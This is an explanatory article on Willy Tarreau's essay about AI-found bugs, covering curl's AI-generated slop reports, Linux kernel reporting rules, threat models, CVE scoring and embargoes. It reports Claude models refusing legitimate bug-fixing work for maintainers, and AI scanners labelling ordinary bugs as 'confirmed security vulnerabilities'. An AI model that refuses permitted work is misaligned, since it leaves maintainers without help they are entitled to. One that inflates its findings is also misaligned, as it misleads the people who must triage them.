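# Willy Tarreau of HAProxy on AI-found bugs and maintainers' access to AI models

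## HAProxy, Willy Tarreau and the essay of November 2026

HAProxy is a free load balancer, a program that receives a website's incoming requests and distributes them among its servers. Willy Tarreau wrote it in 2000 and still leads its development. On 19 November 2026 he published an essay, *On the use of AI-based tools to find bugs in open source software*. It discusses AI models that search code for bugs, the reports people send him with their help, and his failed attempts to get access to the strongest of these models. He complains mostly about the work that begins after someone finds a bug.

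### The program and the company

HAProxy lets a busy website run many servers behind one address. It picks a server for each request, passes the request on and returns the reply. GitHub, Stack Overflow and Slack have used it. According to HAProxy's website, most mainstream Linux distributions ship the program and cloud platforms often install it by default. Nobody has a full count of installations, because the developers learn of a user only when an administrator tells them.

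A load balancer is hard to protect because it must accept traffic from anyone, even if the operator closes ports and locks down the operating system. HAProxy's developers have therefore filled it with checks for states that should be impossible. If one occurs anyway, the program stops at once and records the problem, whereas other software might carry on and corrupt data. This is sensible, but it means that a stranger who can bring about such a state can take the whole site offline. HAProxy Technologies disclosed three such flaws in a security bulletin on the day of Tarreau's essay. In each, crafted web traffic triggered an internal check, and the process stopped and dropped every connection it was handling.

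HAProxy Technologies, the company behind much of this work, was founded in 2013. It sells support, an extended version of the program (HAProxy Enterprise) and a load-balancing appliance (ALOHA). The program remains open source, so anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. HAProxy's *CONTRIBUTING*, a guide for people who want to send in code, describes "a very small core team". Most of the team's members work on HAProxy as part of their day job, while most other participants volunteer their spare time.

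A bug in the free program usually affects the company's products too. The company listed 25 fixed builds for the two November flaws in HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Six were of HAProxy itself and nineteen were of other products that contain it, some free and some paid.

### Tarreau's two roles

Besides leading HAProxy, Tarreau belongs to the security team of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The team receives private reports of security problems and helps get them to the right developers. In April 2026 he sent his colleagues a draft of basic requirements for these reports because their number had grown. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, Tarreau said the kernel list had gone from receiving two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026.

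The essay appeared on the company's blog, but it does not state the company's position. Tarreau opens by calling it "a look at my own personal experience" and adds that it does not reflect the thoughts of everyone at HAProxy Technologies or in the community. He knows first-hand what arrives in his inbox and how his accounts with AI companies have worked. On some other points he reports what people told him, for instance that OpenAI had twice turned down his company's security team for its Daybreak programme. He also writes that several other maintainers confirmed his list of what developers need, but he doesn't name them or say how many there were.

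### One bug, from report to release

On 11 March 2026, Martino Spagnuolo, who publishes as r3verii (2026), began reading HAProxy's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol. Four days later he had found a flaw. A request can announce the length of its contents, and HAProxy should reject any request that ends early, but it skipped this check on one path through the code. The server behind HAProxy could then keep waiting for the missing data and mistake the start of another visitor's request for that data.

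On 16 March Spagnuolo finished a reproducer, an input or program that proves a bug is real by triggering it in unmodified code. He also recorded a video of it working. The next day he sent his report to the project's private security mailing list, and the maintainers, who review, fix and release the code, took over.

Maintainers first triage each report, deciding whether it is true, how serious it is and who should handle it. *CONTRIBUTING* lists some of the questions involved, such as whether the behaviour is expected, under what circumstances it happens, when it began and how a developer can fix it without breaking what the original code was for. To date a bug, developers usually use "git bisect", which searches the project's history for the change that introduced it. A working reproducer sent with the report shows that the bug is real. Without one, a maintainer has to build it or reason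 from the code, and may spend hours on a bug that does not exist.

The maintainer Amaury Denoyelle wrote the fix on 18 March. It was harder than its eight added lines suggest. The faulty shortcut was needed because a well-behaved visitor's software may send the end-of-request signal separately, after all the data, and without the shortcut such requests would hang forever. Denoyelle kept the shortcut and put the missing check inside it. He also made HAProxy cancel only the offending request, so that the rest of the visitor's connection survives. Someone who finds a bug can help by proposing a good patch, but somebody who knows what the code is for still has to judge it.

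*CONTRIBUTING* says the developers spend the most time reviewing other people's code, followed by maintaining older versions, fixing bugs and, last, writing new features. Ideally, it says, the order would be the reverse. Reviewers also insist that the message with each change explain what the problem is, why it is a problem and how the change deals with it. The person who later carries the fix to older versions is often not an expert in that part of the program and has little other information about the fix.

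A backport is a fix carried over to an older version that is still supported. HAProxy's developers maintain several versions, or branches, at once, some for five years. Under the project's rules, they must fix a bug in the development version first and then backport the fix one branch at a time, from newer to older, so that users who upgrade don't encounter a bug that was already fixed in their old branch. Fixes for older branches normally come out later. The old code often differs enough that the fix needs adapting, and the delay allows time to discover problems with the fix in newer versions first.

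The fix for Spagnuolo's bug had no such delay. In the message, Denoyelle asked for backports as far as version 2.6, and the team released corrected versions of five branches on 19 March, two days after the report. Releasing a fix this quickly removes a safety margin, which is one reason it matters whether a bug really is a security problem.

Linux distributions then have to patch the versions they ship. After another HAProxy flaw in February 2026, Vincent Bernat added Denoyelle's five-line fix to the older version that Debian, one of the largest distributions, was still shipping (Debian, 2026).

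The last step is the CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Spagnuolo's bug became CVE-2026-33555 on 13 April, 25 days after the fix became available to users. He published his account the next day and praised the team for fast triage and clear communication.

CVE entries can arrive much later than that, and their severity scores are disputable. On 12 February HAProxy Technologies (2026) released fixes for a flaw that could trap the program in an endless loop, and rated it 7.5 out of 10, or "high". The public record, as reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-26080* (2026), dates from 20 July and has a score of 3.7, or "low". The scores differ because the company considered the attack easy and the loss of service complete, whereas whoever scored the public record considered the attack difficult and the loss partial. Spagnuolo's bug was also disputed. Its finder thought it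 deserved about 8.1, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 4.0. A CVE number is therefore weak evidence of how much a bug matters, though researchers and security firms like to count them.

A finder can skip nearly all of this. Spagnuolo could have stopped on 15 March and sent in a paragraph about a suspected bug. The reproducer and the detailed analysis were courtesies. When Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada reported the February flaws, the developers thanked him on HAProxy's website specifically for a detailed analysis and a working reproducer, which suggests that they do not take either for granted.

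The maintainers have no such freedom, since they must triage even a false report to learn that it is false. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, gives a similar list of tasks on daniel.haxx.se: verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug appeared, and write a public advisory explaining it. He was spending almost all his days on this work.

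### When a bug is a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to cause harm under a project's threat model. If a mistyped line in HAProxy's configuration file crashes the program, that is a bug and should be fixed, but it isn't a vulnerability, because only a trusted administrator can edit the file, and an administrator can already stop HAProxy. If a packet from any stranger on the internet causes the same crash, the bug is a vulnerability, even if the programming mistake is identical.

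A threat model states which attackers and conditions a project defends against. Much like the example, a draft for the web server Apache httpd says that requests from remote, untrusted users must never crash the server, while the administrator is responsible for tuning and configuring it properly. Tarreau wrote threat models for HAProxy and the Linux kernel in 2026, hoping that AI models would read them and stop exaggerating.

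Real cases are often less clear-cut, because both the administrator's choices and the stranger's input play a part. Spagnuolo's attack worked only where an administrator had enabled HTTP/3 and chosen a non-default setting for sharing connections. HAProxy's developers were still right to treat it as a vulnerability, because the setting was legitimate and the attacker needed no privileges.

Outside auditors found that a rule blocking the address "/login" could miss "/log%69n", an encoded spelling that some servers read as the same page. In *Zero crashes, zero compromises*, HAProxy Technologies called this bypass a "myth" and a matter of configuration. Its reason is respectable: other servers treat the two spellings as different pages, and a proxy that merged them could break a working site. Still, an administrator who did not know about the encoding would be exposed.

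When a bug is labelled a vulnerability, developers discuss it privately, hurry out releases and get a CVE, whereas they discuss ordinary bugs publicly and fix them in the next routine update. Ordinary bugs are very common. The project lists 794 known bugs for HAProxy 3.2.3, an outdated release in a branch that has since reached 3.2.26.

In a May 2026 draft for the kernel's documentation, Tarreau wrote that secrecy also makes the best fix less likely, because the few people in a closed discussion may overlook valid uses of the code and can test only so much. He added that most bugs reported through the kernel's security team are regular bugs that reporters misclassified. If he is right, much of the private, urgent work goes to bugs that would have been better handled in public.

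### The essay's claims and its reception

Tarreau argues that AI now finds real bugs, including a few in HAProxy so deep that he wonders whether anyone would have found them otherwise. But most of the AI-assisted reports he receives are unusable. They have no reproducer or patch, and the people who send them often do not understand the supposed bug. Anthropic reserves its strongest model for finding bugs, Claude Mythos, for vetted users, and Tarreau could not get access. The Claude models he can use often refuse to work on bugs. In his view, AI companies therefore help people who report bugs more than those who fix them. He proposes a cheap subscription that would let developers work on public code without these refusals, and says he would pay $20 a month for it.

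Neither Anthropic nor any other maintainer besides Tarreau appears to have replied publicly by early December 2026, about two weeks after the essay came out. So only Tarreau's account of his dealings with the company seems to have been public at that point.

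## 2024 to early 2026: AI bug reports go from mostly false to mostly correct

The reports Tarreau complained about in November 2026 often described a real bug but left him to do the rest of the work. In 2024 and 2025, by contrast, people kept sending maintainers reports of bugs that did not exist. The best-documented case is curl, because Daniel Stenberg counted the reports his project received and wrote about them at length.

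### Invented bugs

Until the end of January 2026 curl ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the vulnerabilities they find. It paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and reports came in through HackerOne, a platform that many projects use for this. In spring 2025 Stenberg, writing as bagder, published a tally in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*. Of 520 reports, 78 were vulnerabilities, 104 were ordinary bugs, and the rest, about two thirds, were neither. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", the usual term for worthless material that someone has generated with AI and not checked.

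AI added convincing detail to false reports, as in one from May 2025 that claimed to have found a new way to attack curl's HTTP/3 code. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg, writes that the report looked legitimate. It named a version of curl, described the test environment, and included a proof of concept and output from GDB, a debugger used to stop a running program and inspect its state. But the function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg (2026) examines what appears to be the same report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides, and adds that the crash did not happen and the values in the processor's registers were made up.

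Stenberg said he "wasted far too much time" on this report and blamed his inexperience. Searching for the function's name takes seconds, but its absence doesn't prove the report false, since an honest reporter may have misremembered the name or tested a modified copy. Debugger output is also normally good evidence, and few people used to bother forging it. The maintainer therefore has to build the right version and run the proof of concept. A crash would prove that a bug exists, but if nothing happens, he still has to work out whether the bug is imaginary or his machine differs from the reporter's.

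Questioning the reporter didn't help. Stenberg said he got back an apology and a new explanation, because the person was passing his questions to a chatbot and pasting in the answers. He estimated that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

He tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He also published a list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which shamed some people but not enough. Finally he ended the bounty and moved security reports to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again* that curl went back to HackerOne a month later, on 1 March, still without paying anyone.

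The money was probably not the main cause. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested removing it might not make much difference. An audience member at his talk said that their project had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in such reports.

### Joshua Rogers's lists

While false reports were still increasing, curl had begun to receive accurate AI-assisted ones. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability, the first report curl had received from anyone who seemed to have used AI accurately. A bigger surprise came in September from Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher who had spent months trying commercial scanners that use language models to read source code. *Hacking with AI SASTs* describes these trials to other security teams.

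Rogers hesitated to write to curl because he didn't want to end up in what he called the "hall of shame". He told the Swedish journal Elektroniktidningen, in *AI slop?*, that he could see the bugs in the code but still worried about being wrong. When Stenberg learned how Rogers had found them, he asked for the complete, unreviewed list and offered to triage it himself. The unreviewed list is better evidence about the software because Rogers usually checked a scanner's results by hand and with other models, and a list he had cleaned up would have reflected his work as much as the scanner's.

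The first list held more than 200 possible problems. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) reported about 50 separate fixes from it, none for a critical bug. Willison searched curl's repository and counted 49 completed changes credited to Rogers's data. More lists followed, from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. By the time of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 17 October 2025, the team had worked through 809 entries and fixed roughly 120 of them, or about 15%. In *Retrospective*, Rogers later put the fixes at around 150 and gave Stenberg's estimate that about 20% of the findings were false positives, meaning bugs that do not exist or that nobody can trigger.

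By those figures, more than half of the entries were neither fixed nor false. Stenberg said many were minor issues that the team did not think worth changing, or findings it did not quite agree with.

The AI scanners found many bugs in curl even though its developers already compiled the code with every warning switched on, ran several older analysis tools over it and fixed whatever those tools flagged. Most such tools can examine only code that they can build, and curl has so many optional parts, for so many operating systems, that nobody can build every combination. The AI scanners read the source directly, and Stenberg thought one of the main reasons they found so much was that they covered code hardly any other tool had checked.

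They also compared the code with its comments and with protocol standards. One comment said that the next line removed a login method from the list of those supported. The line actually toggled the method's entry, so it would add the method if it was not already on the list. An older analyser would not flag that line, because it is legal code. The scanner also flagged that curl, when using the old file-transfer protocol TFTP, accepted packets from any sender partway through a transfer. The TFTP standard requires a client to stick to the server port it started with, and without that check someone on the same network could insert false data. Rogers compared the older tools to spell-checkers and the new ones to grammar checkers. The comparison is fair, though a scanner that relies on comments will also flag correct code when the comment is out of date.

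So for several months curl's maintainers received both very good and very bad AI-assisted bug reports. Stenberg explained that a good tool is powerful when a competent person uses it. The people sending bad reports had often asked a general chatbot to find a vulnerability and forwarded whatever it produced.

### The kernel's mailbox

Reports from strangers also improved in the first months of 2026. Willison quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, as saying in March, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Tarreau's figures for the kernel's security list come from his 31 March comment on the Linux news site LWN, below its post about the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). He gave some figures per week and others per day, and the table converts them all to reports per week.

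| Period | Reports per week to the kernel's security list | What Tarreau said about them |
|---|---|---|
| About two years earlier | 2–3 | The level before the rise |
| The year up to early 2026 | About 10 | The increase was only AI slop |
| January to March 2026 | 35–70 (5–10 a day) | Most are correct |

These figures are Tarreau's own estimates, which he qualified with "maybe" and "probably". The last row also assumes a seven-day week. If he meant only working days, it should be 25 to 50 reports a week. Even 25 is eight times the highest figure for 2024, so the rise would be clear even if his estimates were somewhat off. If more than half of the reports in early 2026 were correct, the team was receiving at least a dozen correct reports a week, several times the total it received each week in 2024. It had to bring in more maintainers to help.

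Stenberg saw the same shift at curl. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributed it mainly to better tools, because HackerOne had changed nothing that could explain it and many other projects reporting the shift did not use HackerOne.

The timing supports him. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* describes a talk in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, presented an internal experiment. A short script went through a program's files one at a time, each time telling the model that it was playing in a hacking contest and asking for the most serious vulnerability in that file. Claude Opus 4.6, which was new in February 2026, found real problems this way, and older models did not. Earlier attempts had needed a good deal of structure and expert guidance. Once a short script was enough, careless reporters could get results much closer to those of careful reporters.

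### The same bug from several people

Tarreau also said that the kernel list was now getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Two people would report the same bug, found with the same tool or slightly different ones. At five to ten reports a day, even one daily duplicate is at least a tenth of the total. Stenberg was getting duplicates too, and they matched in more detail than he thought two humans would produce independently.

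Kroah-Hartman thought this happened because, when one user finds a bug with a public chatbot, the service shares the result with other users who ask similar questions. Samuel (2026) reports this theory in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, in a French summary of a talk from August. A reader replied with a simpler explanation, that everyone is asking the same four or five models the same kind of question.

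The reader is probably right. A model does not learn from a conversation in time to repeat it to somebody else the next day. The company would have to retrain it or pass the text along some other way. Kroah-Hartman's evidence is that similar reports arrive almost together, which is what would happen if many people ran Carlini's script on the same files. Stenberg's slides also attribute duplicates to people running the same tools. He has also noticed duplicates after curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, because many researchers immediately give them to their models and ask for similar mistakes, so they all start searching in the same place on the same day.

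Duplicate reports waste effort, but they also suggest that attackers could find the same bugs. If two strangers search the same code and half of the bugs on the first one's list are also on the second one's, a third person with similar tools should expect to find about half of the first list too, and may not report those bugs. Tarreau concluded that these bugs were within reach of criminals and that embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy before a fix comes out, would probably disappear. This reasoning applies only to bugs that several people find, not to a bug that took one person an unusually strong model or weeks of patience.

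### Correct, but rarely a vulnerability

In April 2026 Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other open-source projects were also getting more and better reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 28 projects that were, including curl, HAProxy, the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and git. He called the poll unscientific. Maintainers who had noticed no change had little reason to answer, so the poll cannot show what share of projects were affected. But the replies make it very unlikely that the change was limited to curl and the kernel.

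curl's own figures are a better measure of accuracy. By April, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. Later in the year, Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner* put the average share of "just a bug" reports in 2026 at about 43%. The same post reviews 45 supposed vulnerabilities that curl received on 5 November from a scanning service run by Anthropic. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, since it proposed replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

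| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty, to spring 2025 | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Reports in 2026 | About 15% | About 43% | About 42% |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The share of vulnerabilities hardly changes while the share of ordinary bugs quadruples, so nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from bugs that are real but not dangerous. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the middle one combines a figure from April with one from the autumn and probably includes some slop from the first weeks of the year. By November curl had also become stricter about what it accepted as a minor vulnerability, which moves some findings from the first column to the second.

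A steady percentage can also be misleading, because the number of reports was growing so fast. Stenberg wrote, in a collection of posts headed by *ignore the slop*, that in May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If about the same share were vulnerabilities, their number had also grown four- or fivefold. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

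Kroah-Hartman's estimate for the kernel is less favourable. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, the slides for his August talk (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), he wrote "The bots lie" and put even the "best" models as wrong a quarter of the time. Samuel's summary gives a quarter to a third. Kroah-Hartman labelled all of this as personal opinion. His estimate is consistent with Tarreau's "most of these reports are correct", since it leaves two thirds to three quarters of the findings true. But if the same share held for the 35 to 70 reports that reached the kernel list each week, some 9 to 23 of them would be false. That is about the weekly number of false reports in the list's year of slop, and possibly twice as many. The new ones are also harder to recognise. According to Samuel's summary, separating real bugs from false ones takes great competence in the code concerned.

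Some maintainers say that most reports are correct, while others say that hardly any describe a vulnerability. Both can be right, because a report can correctly describe a bug that isn't a vulnerability. A model can often find a bug from the source code alone. Judging whether the bug is a vulnerability also requires knowing who controls the input, how people use the program and what other obstacles an attacker would face.

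Rogers's first report to curl, for example, correctly identified a memory error in the code for Kerberos, a login system, as used with the file-transfer protocol FTP. But that code was already so broken that nobody could have logged in with it, so no attacker could reach the error. It was therefore not a vulnerability, and the curl project deleted the code. Stenberg also describes AI-assisted reports that depend on sequences of options no real application would use, or on failures so constant that any developer would notice them at once.

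The way these searches are set up encourages exaggeration. A script like Carlini's prompts the model to find a vulnerability, and the most serious one, so the model reports whatever it finds as a vulnerability. When someone ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos on curl in May 2026, the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that the documentation already described. People also find it hard to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. On 17 April Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then, on reflection, reclassified it as "just a bug".

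AI-assisted reports can still reveal serious flaws. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The curl project rated its severity high, making it the project's first vulnerability at that level since October 2023. The attack required many conditions, and a crash was more likely than code execution, but a maintainer who had stopped reading AI-assisted reports would have missed the flaw.

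The share of reports that look serious is even smaller in Tarreau's backlog than in curl's. In November 2026 HAProxy had 300 to 400 reports waiting from scans with two AI models, and two or three of them, at most 1%, looked serious at first glance. Tarreau wrote that the reports people send him almost never include a reproducer, whereas Stenberg said in the autumn that AI-assisted reports often come with good ones. This may be because the programs differ. Curl is a command that a model can quickly run by itself, while a bug in a load balancer or a kernel may appear only with particular hardware or several machines exchanging traffic.

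Stenberg says in his slides that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can close a report once he is sure the bug is invented, but if the bug is real he has to read several hundred lines of explanation, decide whether anyone could exploit it, and fix it either way.

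## April to June 2026: new rules for reports and the dispute over secrecy

On 26 April 2026, Tarreau proposed three changes to the page that explains how to report security bugs in the Linux kernel. They set out when reporters don't need to copy the security team, which bugs don't need private handling, and what reports of AI-found bugs must contain. He wrote in the cover letter that the text was probably not perfect, but that the team could already point reporters to it and "observe the effects".

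### The three patches

Until then, the rule on the page was to write to the maintainers of the affected code and always copy the security team. Tarreau's first patch requires the copy only for messages with one or two recipients, which might otherwise get lost. With more recipients, people should copy the team only on their first few reports or when they need help, for instance after a week without a reply. The change mostly affects people who send many reports. The team no longer gets a copy of every message that other maintainers are already handling.

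The second patch narrows the private list to bugs that give an attacker an ability they should not have on a correctly configured production system, are easy to exploit and threaten many users. Most other bugs should go through the normal public channels. The first version also listed the kinds of bugs that do not qualify. On 3 May, at Kroah-Hartman's suggestion, Tarreau moved that list into a separate threat model, which developers can extend without revising the reporting rules.

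Under the third patch, AI-assisted reports should begin with a short summary, use plain text and stick to consequences that the reporter can verify, such as "any user can gain this privilege". Reporters should have their AI tool write a reproducer and a fix, and test both before sending anything. Tarreau asked for the fix partly because he thinks many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. Reports that don't follow this guidance may be ignored.

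The Linux kernel's full *Security bugs* page goes further and says that a bug nobody can reproduce is by definition not exploitable. Taken literally, that is wrong, because an honest reporter can fail to reproduce a bug that depends on rare timing, and an attacker who keeps trying for a month can still exploit it. It makes more sense as a triage rule, because it leaves the work of proving the bug to the person who has an AI model available and chose to look for bugs.

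Tarreau added the most controversial rule on 8 May to address concerns Kroah-Hartman had raised. Anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because the team has seen such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". The reporter should mention that a reproducer exists but not post it, and maintainers can ask for it privately. Kroah-Hartman replied that this looked good to him (Greg KH, 2026).

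The kernel developers adopted all three patches in mid-May, while preparing Linux 7.1. In *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*, Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer, said he was hurrying them out in the hope that some bug reporters "might actually read and pay attention to" them.

Later additions to the page address AI assistants directly. An assistant must give the exact version it examined, describe the problem and the conditions that trigger it, and include the reproducer or say what state it is in. It must also list the recipients for the human who will send the report. The patch goes to the maintainers and a public list, while the report and the reproducer go to the maintainers only.

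These instructions conflict for someone with a borderline bug found by AI. Elsewhere, the same page assumes that an AI-assisted report will itself appear on a public list, but it also advises anyone unsure whether a bug is a security bug to report it privately. The "public" rule also depends on people admitting that they used AI, and curl's reporters soon stopped admitting it when Stenberg asked.

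### What a threat model changes

The Linux kernel's threat model starts with the kernel's security guarantees. Ordinary users of a shared machine must not be able to read each other's private files or memory, change the kernel's settings or bring the machine down. A bug that violates one of these guarantees is a vulnerability.

The list of what does not count as a security bug is much longer. It includes bugs that affect only outdated kernels, debugging features, anything done with full root privileges, and attacks that need physical access to a machine not configured to resist them. It also includes attacks that take far more effort than they are worth, such as building a keyboard emulator to retrieve seven leftover bytes of memory. Developers still want to hear about these problems if the kernel could do better, but they will handle them as ordinary bugs.

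Some of the exclusions are debatable. One covers malicious file system images, which are disks whose contents someone has crafted to crash or take over the kernel that opens them. The kernel's developers say that opening, or mounting, a disk is a privileged act and that administrators are responsible for the disks they mount. Yet many desktop systems mount a USB stick as soon as somebody plugs it in, without any decision by an administrator. The developers can answer that the Linux distribution chose this behaviour, and the document does say that distributions have their own threat models. This division of responsibility is fair, but it does not help the laptop's owner. Tarreau's May drafts said such bugs were "generally" not security bugs. The current text drops that word and extends the exclusion to hardware devices that violate their specifications.

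The document also treats a bug as only a weakness if an attacker must first break through another protection to use it. Attackers often combine bugs in this way. Tim Shephard, who reports AI-found bugs to open-source projects, warned in May that AI would make it easier to chain "individually modest bugs". Leaving a weakness for a routine fix gives such attackers more time to use it.

These documents affect AI reports because many scanners, like coding assistants, explore a project's files and read anything that looks like a policy. Nesbitt (2026), in *not a security issue*, ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl, whose disclosure policy names sixteen kinds of problem that are not security issues. One scanner found that a curl function for processing form fields calls itself once per field, with no limit. It built a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed curl, and kept the crash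 output. Then it noted that an attacker would need control of the user's configuration or command line, a case the policy excludes, and filed the problem as an ordinary bug.

The scanner found the bug either way, and the policy changed only the label. Without the policy, a maintainer would probably have received a report of a stack overflow with a real crash attached, and had to work out for himself that no attacker could use it.

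Nesbitt thinks the policy worked because it is specific and gives reasons. It excludes endless transfers, for instance, because applications must already cope with stalled connections. A scanner can compare a finding with that rule and apply the reasoning to cases the policy does not list. A general statement that denial of service is out of scope would give the scanner much less guidance.

Nesbitt found less noise in curl's results than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy. This suggests that a policy helps, but people have examined curl's code unusually thoroughly, so its results might have been cleaner anyway. Running the same scanner on the same code with and without the policy would be a better test. Nesbitt also says that a policy cannot help when somebody submits an invented bug through a form. And a scanner that applies exclusions literally will demote a real vulnerability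 if the maintainers' policy wrongly excludes it.

Tarreau hoped that HAProxy's threat model would steer AI models in the same way. HAProxy Technologies' judgements of particular bugs suggest which ones it counts as vulnerabilities. The company treats a crash that any visitor can cause on a standard build as a vulnerability, as it did with the three flaws in November. But it expects the administrator to write access rules that cover encoded addresses and to give the program enough memory.

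In his essay on HAProxy's blog, Tarreau said the two documents had "noticeably reduced the rate of boring reports" on both projects, but he gave no figures. He considered the improvement on Linux still insufficient because some researchers scan old versions that lack the new files. This fits the explanation that models read whatever is in the code they are given.

The kernel security team, though, might see fewer weak reports for a simpler reason. Under the patches, frequent reporters should stop copying the team, and people with AI-found bugs should treat them as public. Both rules would reduce the team's mail even if the reports were as bad as before. This doesn't apply to HAProxy, so Tarreau's impression of that project is better evidence. But the models also improved during those months, and his account isn't enough to separate the two effects.

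### CVE-2026-55204

People outside a project also don't have to follow its threat model. In June 2026 the security researcher Tristan Madani reported a bug in HAProxy's code for HPACK, the method HTTP/2 uses to compress request headers. HAProxy keeps recently used headers in a table and sometimes has to reorganise it. If HAProxy's memory pool is exhausted, the function that does this can fail and return a null pointer, a value that refers to nothing. The code that called the function did not check for this and would crash when it tried to use the missing table.

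HAProxy (2026) said in an advisory that the bug was first reported to the project as minor, and that the demonstration used a modified version of the program. Neither the company nor Madani could reproduce the crash on a standard build. VulnCheck, a security firm authorised to issue CVE numbers, nevertheless published the bug as CVE-2026-55204 on 18 June and scored it 8.7 out of 10, or "high".

The company considered the real risk low because of how Linux manages memory. By default, Linux lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, assuming they will not use it all at once. If memory runs out, the kernel kills a program to free some. A request for memory therefore rarely fails in the way this bug requires. The kernel would normally kill HAProxy first, and HAProxy would be offline either way. An administrator can configure Linux to refuse requests for more memory than it can supply,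 but the company says very few do.

VulnCheck's score is easier to defend than the advisory suggests. The score measures how severe an attack would be, and under the scoring system's rules, assessors assume that the software is already in whatever configuration the attack needs. The score therefore isn't affected by how few administrators use the unusual memory setting. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-55204* (2026) reproduces VulnCheck's assessment, whose main entries are that a successful attack lets a stranger on the internet crash the program without a password or any action by a user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the attack as one that could be automated, and the Linux vendors Red Hat and SUSE both rated the bug "important".

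These ratings provide little independent support. CISA recorded its decision about 80 minutes after the CVE appeared, which left little time for testing, and the vendors may have relied on VulnCheck's description. CISA also recorded no exploitation. In September, a forecasting model used by many security teams estimated about a 0.5% chance that anyone would exploit the bug within 30 days.

VulnCheck's assessment is weak in listing no special requirements for the attack and rating its complexity as low. Under the rules, assessors should assume the necessary configuration, which includes a memory setting. But exhausted memory is a condition that the attacker has to bring about or wait for, and nobody has shown how to exhaust it on a standard build. On the older version of the scale, VulnCheck's entries give a score of 7.5. Changing the complexity to high lowers the score to 5.9, or "medium",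 which seems more accurate. HAProxy's three November flaws also scored 7.5, and a visitor could trigger each of them on an ordinary installation.

HAProxy's developers fixed the missing check anyway. The company also published an advisory, listed fixed builds and explained the score to its customers, saying it did so because somebody had filed a CVE with a high score. The bug had first been reported as minor, but it was now public and other people had deadlines to meet because of it.

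### The argument against embargoes

The kernel's rule that AI-found bugs are public rests on an argument that several maintainers discussed in April and May on oss-security, a public mailing list about security in open-source software. Jeremy Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, opened the discussion. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a large collection of programs for running cloud services. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a bug that AI had found, and to stop keeping such bugs secret. Tarreau answered that he was increasingly doing this already. His argument goes roughly like this:

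1. If one person has found a bug with an AI model, others can find it with similar tools.
2. An attacker needs to find it only once.
3. So users are in danger for as long as the maintainers hold back the fix.
4. Maintainers should therefore fix the bug and release the fix at once.

Others do find the same bugs. Clemens Lang told the list that independent groups were reporting the same problem while it was still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman was seeing duplicate reports of kernel bugs within the few days it takes to merge a fix. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a kernel flaw that a second researcher reported nine hours after the first.

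But these examples come from very popular software, and maintainers naturally remember bugs that were reported twice. Lucas Holt, who maintains a smaller project, pointed out that just because somebody else could find a bug in it with AI doesn't mean anyone is looking. He did not expect 90 days of secrecy, but he wanted a few days to test a fix before releasing it. Even a large project does not always get duplicates. A reporter posting as ROI AI had sent OpenStack a dozen issues and wrote that Stanley had yet to call any of them a duplicate.

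One of Stanley's colleagues objected more generally that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else can find a bug with AI is like saying that someone with enough time and money can find any bug. That goes too far, since AI has made the search much cheaper, but the colleague is right that "others can find it" is not enough. The likelihood that they will find it before the fix is out matters more, and it depends heavily on the length of the embargo.

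The table gives a simple calculation. It assumes that the chance of somebody else finding a bug stays the same from week to week.

| Chance that someone else finds the bug in a given week | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | Over 99% |

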